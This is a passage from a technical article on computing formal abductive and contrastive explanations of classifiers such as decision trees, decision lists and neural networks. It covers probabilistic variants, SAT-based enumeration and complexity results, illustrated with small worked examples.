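which is never negative. In the rule set, fixing z lowers the share for two inputs from 1/2 to 1/4 but raises it for the other six from 1/2 to 3/4. The average therefore rises to 5/8.

If the features are also independent, the average for sufficient sets is supermodular, which means that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. The length of the animal shows this:

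| Features already fixed | Average without length | Average with length | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37/72 | 39/72 | 2/72 |
| teeth | 38/72 | 42/72 | 4/72 |
| gills | 62/72 | 66/72 | 4/72 |
| gills and teeth | 64/72 | 72/72 | 8/72 |

For contrastive sets, the corresponding measure is the average probability that redrawing the features in S changes the class. It equals 1 minus the average probability that the class stays the same when all the other features are fixed, so it also never falls as features are added to S. When features are independent, it is submodular, meaning that a feature adds at most as much to a set as to any subset of it. Bassan and colleagues show that the measures for single inputs lack these properties even when all inputs are equally likely.

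(They also write that a required probability of 1 recovers the exact definitions. This is true for sufficient sets. An exact contrastive explanation, however, needs only a positive probability of changing the class, and the probability can't be 1 if redrawing may return the original values.)

When exceptions are allowed, the minimal global sufficient reason is no longer always unique. If we require an average of 64/72 in the animal list, {1, 2} and {1, 4} are both minimal. For the majority vote of 21, there is a threshold at which every set of 11 votes is minimal, so there are 352,716 minimal sets instead of one.

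But because the average never falls, removing one feature at a time does lead to a subset-minimal global set. Bassan and colleagues conclude that this takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, and for any model that classifies inputs quickly if the distribution is a dataset. For a single prediction, no polynomial-time method finds a subset-minimal probabilistic sufficient set for decision trees with independent features unless P = NP. The same is true of both sufficient and contrastive sets for neural networks and tree ensembles when the distribution is a dataset.

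Their results on minimum sets are of limited use. They prove that adding the most helpful feature at each step finds a global contrastive set that is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For sufficient sets, the factor also depends on how unevenly a feature's contribution varies. Both results assume that the distribution is a dataset and that its features are independent. Taken literally, such a dataset has to contain every combination of the values that occur in it, so among 1,000 rows at most nine features can vary, which is few enough to try every subset.

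### Looking for the best few features

Koriche and Bounia criticize this setting because a small dataset covers a negligible part of the input space. They reverse the task by fixing a maximum number k of features and looking for the set with the highest average, which they call global relevance. They assume two classes and independent features, each with finitely many values that all have positive probability. Their method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it must be able to query the model on inputs of its choice.

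Suppose we write the two classes as +1 and −1 and group the inputs that agree on K. The relevance of K is then (1 + W)/2, where W is the average over the groups of the squared mean class. For gills, the mean is −1 among animals with gills and 2/3 among the rest, so W = (1 + 4/9)/2 = 13/18, which again gives a relevance of 31/36.

W is also a sum of squared Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient belongs to a group of features and measures how strongly those features jointly affect the class. The method estimates the large coefficients from queries, discards features with little influence and tries every set of at most k remaining features. With a chosen probability, the relevance of the result is within ε of the best possible. The running time is polynomial in the number of features but exponential in k.

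The greedy method, which chooses one feature at a time, can fail if features matter only in combination. In a parity model, no feature helps until all the others are fixed. On artificial models of this kind with at least two relevant features, the greedy method found the best set in 7 of 120 runs, while the Fourier method found it every time.

Koriche and Bounia also trained neural networks on nine public datasets with 8 to 20 features. The Fourier method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211, but the greedy method's sets were never more than 0.018 below the best relevance. On the five datasets reported in detail, with k=5, the greedy method took a fraction of a second and the Fourier method took 4 to 41 minutes. For most purposes, the time saved seems to justify the small loss in relevance. The formal guarantee was also weak in these experiments, because ε was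 0.35 and relevance always lies between 0.5 and 1.

A few features may not be enough to preserve the class reliably. For a tic-tac-toe model, the best three squares were the center and two corners, and fixing them preserved the class with a probability of only 67%. Assuming that features are independent also allows impossible inputs again. In the animal list, animals with both gills and a beak would have a positive probability, so they would count toward the relevance of every set. Koriche and Bounia leave distributions with dependent features to future work.

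## How hard each kind of explanation is to compute

If exceptions aren't allowed, the simplest way to find a local abductive explanation is the deletion algorithm, the procedure described earlier that drops one feature at a time as long as the others still guarantee the class. For the animal (1, 0, 0, 1), which has class 0 because of its gills, trying the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives:

| Feature tried | Do the others still guarantee class 0? | Set afterwards |
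|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, {2, 3, 4} does | {2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | no, (0, 1, 0, 1) has class 1 | {2, 3, 4} |
| 3 | yes, {2, 4} does | {2, 4} |
| 4 | no, (0, 0, 0, 0) has class 1 | {2, 4} |

Checking the features in reverse order gives a different result, {1}. The algorithm drops features 4, 3 and 2 because gills (feature 1) alone guarantee class 0, and it must keep feature 1. Both runs take four checks because the algorithm tests each feature only once.

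Of the 24 possible orders, the eight that put feature 1 before both 2 and 4 return {2, 4}, and the other 16 return {1}. Any explanation can be reached by trying all the features outside it first, so some order always leads to a minimum explanation. But 20 features have more than two quintillion orders.

The same method finds the other kinds of explanation, but a global one requires first finding a complete input of the right class.

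### How a SAT solver performs a check

To check a set of features, we determine whether any input agrees with the instance on those features but has another class. For the animal list, we can look through all 24 inputs. With 50 yes-or-no features, ten of them fixed, there would be 2⁴⁰ inputs, or about a trillion. A SAT solver searches for a suitable input without listing them all. When some of its choices lead to a contradiction, it records a new constraint that rules out the combination responsible, which can eliminate a huge number of inputs at once.

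Ignatiev and Marques-Silva show how to write a check on a decision list as a logical formula. A rule fires if its condition holds and no earlier condition does. A set X is sufficient for class c if no input satisfies

(xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X) ∧ (no rule with class c fires)

In the animal list, the first and third rules give class 0. The first doesn't fire if x1=0. The third doesn't fire if x4 is not 1 or if an earlier condition, x1=1 or x2=1, holds. Together, these requirements amount to

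x1=0 ∧ (x2=1 ∨ x4≠1)

To check {2, 3, 4} for our animal, we add x2=0, x3=0 and x4=1. This contradicts the part in brackets, so the solver finds no solution, which means the set is sufficient. To check {3, 4}, we add only x3=0 and x4=1. The solver then finds the solution (0, 1, 0, 1), so this set is not sufficient. Solvers work with yes-or-no variables, so we encode length as three variables, one for each value, and require exactly one of them to be true.

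This formulation also connects explanations to the older task of finding out why a set of constraints has no solution. Together, the animal's four feature values contradict the formula above. Abductive explanations are the minimal groups of values that contradict it on their own, and contrastive explanations are the minimal groups whose removal resolves the contradiction. Researchers had already developed good tools for finding both.

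### Listing both local kinds together

Because abductive and contrastive explanations are each other's minimal hitting sets, one procedure can list both. It repeatedly finds a smallest set of features that hits all the contrastive explanations found so far and doesn't contain an abductive explanation already found. If this set is sufficient, it is a new abductive explanation, and it is minimal because none of its proper subsets hits all the contrastive explanations. If it isn't sufficient, the solver returns an input of another class. The features on which that input differs from the instance contain a new contrastive explanation, which the deletion algorithm extracts.

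For (1, 0, 0, 1), a run might go as follows:

| Round | Proposed set | Result of the check | New explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | { } | (0, 1, 0, 0) has class 1 | contrastive {1, 2} |
| 2 | {2} | (0, 0, 0, 0) has class 1 | contrastive {1, 4} |
| 3 | {1} | sufficient | abductive {1} |
| 4 | {2, 4} | sufficient | abductive {2, 4} |

In round 1, the input found differs from the animal on features 1, 2 and 4, and feature 4 turns out to be unnecessary. The procedure stops after round 4 because no further set qualifies. By then it must have found every contrastive explanation. If it had missed one, the features outside that explanation would share at least one feature with each contrastive explanation found, since no contrastive explanation contains another. Those features would also not be sufficient, so they would form a set that still qualified, and the procedure would not have stopped.

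Every round produces exactly one explanation. The procedure tries the smallest sets first, so the first abductive explanation it finds also has the minimum size.

In 2021, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested this method on 72 public datasets. They split each dataset into five parts and used CN2, an established rule-learning algorithm, to train five decision lists, each on four of the parts. The 360 lists had between 6 and 2,055 rules. For each list, they tried to compute every explanation of every row of the full dataset within 30 minutes on a laptop.

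All 360 runs finished within the time limit, although the largest formula had almost four million clauses ("or" statements). One run found 248,825 contrastive explanations, so each took at most about seven milliseconds on average. Most rows had a single abductive explanation and several contrastive ones. Contrastive explanations never averaged more than 2.8 features, while abductive ones averaged as many as 15.8 on some datasets.

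Two variants, one that looks for contrastive explanations first and one that lists only those, also finished every run, but the version described above was the fastest overall.

These timings are now five years old, and they concern only decision lists.

### The vocabulary of hardness

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a short proof can confirm every "yes", and coNP contains those for which a short proof can confirm every "no". Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is typically a coNP problem, because a single input can prove that the set is insufficient. A problem is NP-hard or coNP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in that class. Most researchers think no such algorithm exists.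 A hard problem that also belongs to the class is called NP-complete or coNP-complete.

Some hard problems become manageable when a certain quantity k is small, such as the number of rules in a model. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time

f(k) × nᶜ

where n is the size of the input and the exponent c doesn't depend on k. This is much better than a time of nᵏ. If n is 100 and k is 5, then 2ᵏ × n² is 320,000, but nᵏ is ten billion. Problems that are W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard for k are probably not fixed-parameter tractable.

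Ordyniak and colleagues used these concepts in their 2025 paper to classify all four kinds of explanation, for models with yes-or-no features and two classes. Their main results for a single model are:

| | Tree, subset-minimal | Tree, minimum | Decision set or list, subset-minimal | Decision set or list, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local abductive | polynomial | NP-hard | coNP-hard | NP-hard and coNP-hard |
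| Local contrastive | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Global abductive | polynomial | probably not polynomial | coNP-hard | NP-hard and coNP-hard |
| Global contrastive | polynomial | probably not polynomial | coNP-hard | NP-hard and coNP-hard |

### Why trees are easier

We can check a decision tree without a solver by cutting off every branch that conflicts with the fixed values and seeing whether the remaining leaves all have the same class. Since each check is fast and the deletion algorithm needs only one per feature, it finds a subset-minimal explanation in polynomial time.

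The tree for the three-feature rule set shows why minimum explanations are harder to compute. It tests x first, then y if x=1 or z if x=0. The input (1, 0, 0) has class 0. Two leaves have class 1, one reached when x=1 and y=1 and the other when x=0 and z=1. The input conflicts with the first leaf's conditions on {y} and with the second's on {x, z}.

Reaching either leaf is enough to get class 1, so the smaller set, {y}, is the minimum contrastive explanation. In general, we can find a minimum contrastive explanation by going through the leaves once. But to guarantee class 0, we have to block both leaves by fixing at least one feature from each set, which gives the abductive explanations {x, y} and {y, z}. Finding a minimum abductive explanation therefore means finding a smallest hitting set, which is NP-hard.

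Ordyniak and colleagues prove that every hitting-set problem can arise in this way. For the sets {a, b} and {b, c}, their construction gives a tree that assigns class 1 only to the inputs with ones on exactly a and b or exactly b and c. The all-zeros input has class 0, and to guarantee that class we have to fix at least one feature from each set at 0. Feature b is in both sets, so {b} is the minimum explanation. The tree is small enough that a fast method for finding minimum explanations of trees would also solve the hitting-set problem quickly. The problem is also W[2]-hard when parameterized by the size of the explanation, so even if we look only for short explanations, we probably can't do much better than trying every short set of features.

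It is not known whether finding a minimum global explanation is NP-hard. Ordyniak and colleagues give a reduction from the graph problem of finding k vertices that are all connected to one another. The tree they construct grows with 2ᵏ, so the construction takes too long to prove NP-hardness. The reduction does show that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding minimum global explanations would make every problem in W[1] fixed-parameter tractable, which few researchers expect.

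### Do all inputs get the same class?

For decision sets and lists, much of the difficulty comes from the simpler problem of deciding whether the model gives every input the same class. In a tree, one can check this by looking at the leaves, but in a decision set one has to find out whether the conditions together cover every input, as "x=1 and y=1", "x=0" and "y=0" do. When the conditions can overlap, this is coNP-complete, even if none of them has more than three tests.

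An algorithm that finds subset-minimal abductive explanations would also determine whether every input has the same class. If every input does, nothing needs to be fixed, so the only such explanation is the empty set. Otherwise, the empty set isn't an explanation. One could therefore run the algorithm on any input and check whether the result is empty. The same argument works for both global kinds, with the empty assignment in place of the empty set.

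The problem remains even if we exclude models with only one class, as Marques-Silva does, because we can add a new feature u to the model and the test u=1 to each condition. For an input with u=1 that satisfies one of the conditions, {u} is then an abductive explanation exactly when the original conditions cover every input.

For global explanations, even finding an input from which to start deleting values can be hard. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that deciding whether a decision list ever predicts a given class is NP-complete. They turn each "or" statement in a formula into a rule that gives class 0 if the statement is false. The last rule gives class 1 to any remaining input, so an input gets class 1 only if it makes all the statements true. Finding such an input therefore means satisfying the formula.

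### Why local contrastive explanations behave differently

A local contrastive explanation only requires that some changed input have another class. It is NP-hard to find out whether one exists, because that means finding out whether the model ever outputs more than one class. But a candidate is easy to test. With yes-or-no features, every feature in a minimum contrastive explanation has to flip, so one can flip them all and run the model once to see whether the class changes.

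This makes short contrastive explanations easy to find for any model that classifies inputs quickly, including neural networks. With 100 features, there are only 5,050 sets of one or two features to try. The number of sets of up to k features out of n grows like nᵏ, so trying them all becomes impractical as k grows. For the other three kinds, checking even one set can be hard, and deciding whether the empty set is an explanation is already coNP-hard.

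If the conditions in a decision list are short, Ordyniak and colleagues can do much better. Their algorithm picks a rule of another class and makes the fewest changes needed to satisfy its condition. If an earlier rule still fires, it has to change one of the features in that rule's condition, and it tries each of them in turn. For (1, 0, 0, 1) in the animal list, there are two rules with class 1:

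- To satisfy "if x2=1", we give the animal many teeth. The first rule still fires, so we also remove the gills, and the result is {1, 2}.
- The last rule has no condition, so we only have to stop the earlier ones from firing. We remove the gills to stop the first rule and change the length to stop the third, which gives {1, 4}.

If each condition has at most *a* tests and we allow at most *k* changes, there are at most *aᵏ* combinations to try for each rule. For three tests and four changes, this is at most 81, compared with almost four million ways to choose four features out of 100.

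Their paper also proves that finding minimum explanations of all four kinds is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of rules in a set or list, and that the same is true of trees if one class has few leaves. These results are probably not practical, because the running time depends on a complexity measure called rank-width, which they can only bound by 3 × 2³ʳ for a list with r rules. With four rules, the bound is already 12,288, and the running time may grow very quickly with rank-width.

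Decision trees lose their computational advantage when they are combined. Finding just a subset-minimal explanation is hard when many trees vote on the class, even if each tree has only two tests. A few trees can be merged into one, but their leaf counts multiply. Merging three trees with 20 leaves each produces up to 8,000 leaves, and merging ten such trees produces up to about ten trillion.

### Two results on global explanations that seem to conflict

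Bassan and colleagues find that minimum global sufficient reasons for decision trees can be computed in polynomial time, while finding minimum local ones is NP-complete. Ordyniak and colleagues find that minimum global abductive explanations of trees are hard to compute. Both global results are correct because they concern different kinds of explanation. A global sufficient reason is one set of features for every input, while a global abductive explanation is a partial assignment of feature values for one class.

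A model has only one minimal global sufficient reason, so the deletion algorithm always finds the minimum one. For a tree, each check compares pairs of leaves with different classes. A set passes only if the two paths in every pair require different values of at least one feature in the set. Otherwise, two inputs could agree on the whole set and still reach different classes. In the tree for the three-feature rule set, {y, z} fails because the path with x=1 and y=1 conflicts with the path with x=0 and z=0 only on x. The inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) follow these paths and agree on y and z, but have different classes.

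A classifier can have a huge number of global abductive explanations, and they may differ in length. Deletion finds one quickly, but not necessarily the shortest.

The comparison between local and global feature sets comes out differently for other models:

| Model | Checking a local set | Minimum local set | Checking a global set | Minimum global set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
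| Linear model (perceptron) | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Neural network with hidden layers | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

A single prediction of a linear model is easy to explain because each feature has a fixed weight. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and the class is 1 if 5a + 3b + 2c is at least 6. The input (1, 1, 1) has a total of 10, which can fall by 4 without changing the class. Freeing c, or letting it take either value, can lower the total by 2, and freeing b can lower it by another 3. We can therefore free c but not both, which leaves {a, b} as a minimum explanation. The same method works for any linear model: free the features in order of how far each could move the total toward the threshold, smallest first, and stop when freeing the next one could change the class.

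Computing a global set requires knowing whether a feature ever matters. Here, c matters only if some combination of a and b gives a total of at least 4 but less than 6. Choosing a alone gives 5, so c does matter. With many features, this is a version of the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total. It is hard only if the weights have many digits, because with small whole numbers one can list all the possible totals. It would also be easy if the features could take any value between 0 and 1, because the totals would then fill an interval. Bassan and colleagues present their result as evidence that linear models are easier to interpret locally than globally. That is fair for yes-or-no features, but the difficulty comes from the arithmetic of the weights and doesn't show that people find these models hard to understand.

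For neural networks, a single check is already coNP-complete. Finding a minimum local set also requires searching many candidate sets, which raises the problem to Σ₂ᵖ, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. A minimum global set can be found without this search, by running one check per feature with a neural network verifier.

The same pattern holds for questions about a single feature in a free binary decision diagram, which is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, as long as no path tests a feature twice. Bassan and colleagues prove that checking whether such a diagram ever uses the feature takes polynomial time, but that confirming that no abductive explanation of a given prediction contains it is coNP-complete. An auditor could quickly establish whether the diagram uses ethnicity at all, but may need much longer to find out whether ethnicity occurs in any explanation of one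 applicant's refusal. Both questions are easy for an ordinary decision tree. We can read all the contrastive explanations of a prediction off the leaves with other classes, and a feature occurs in one of them exactly when it occurs in an abductive explanation.

### From worst cases to practice

If a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proofs rely on specially constructed models, such as a decision set that encodes a difficult logical formula, and models learned from data may be nothing like them. Marques-Silva calls it a common misconception that such problems can't be solved at scale. Modern SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, and he cites work in which formal explanations of random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, took less time to compute than explanations from heuristic tools.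 The 2021 study supports him. Finding even one abductive explanation of a decision list is hard in theory, but the researchers could list all the abductive explanations for every model in the study.

Solvers that work well on some models may not work well on others. Listing all the explanations of one German credit prediction by boosted trees took over three minutes, and early formal methods could handle only very small neural networks. Some tasks are slow with any solver because the output is so large. For example, a program that lists all the abductive explanations of the unanimous vote of 21 has to write out 352,716 of them.

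If the solver doesn't finish a check in time, the deletion algorithm can keep the feature and move on. The resulting explanation may not be minimal, but it is still sufficient, because the algorithm drops a feature only after proving that the remaining ones are enough.

Ordyniak and colleagues suggest that results like theirs can help people choose between types of models, and they find it striking that decision sets are harder to explain than trees despite their simple rules. Part of the difference arises because the running time of an algorithm for trees is polynomial in the size of the tree, which may be far larger than a decision set for the same function. For example, suppose a model has ten pairs of features and gives class 1 if both features in some pair are 1, and class 0 otherwise. A decision set needs ten conditions to represent this model, but a tree needs at least 1,024 leaves.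 There are 1,024 inputs with exactly one zero in each pair, all of class 0. Changing any zero to a one gives class 1, so the path for each input has to test all ten of its zeros, and no two of these inputs can share a path. Converting a decision set into a tree to explain it faster could therefore take more time than it saves.
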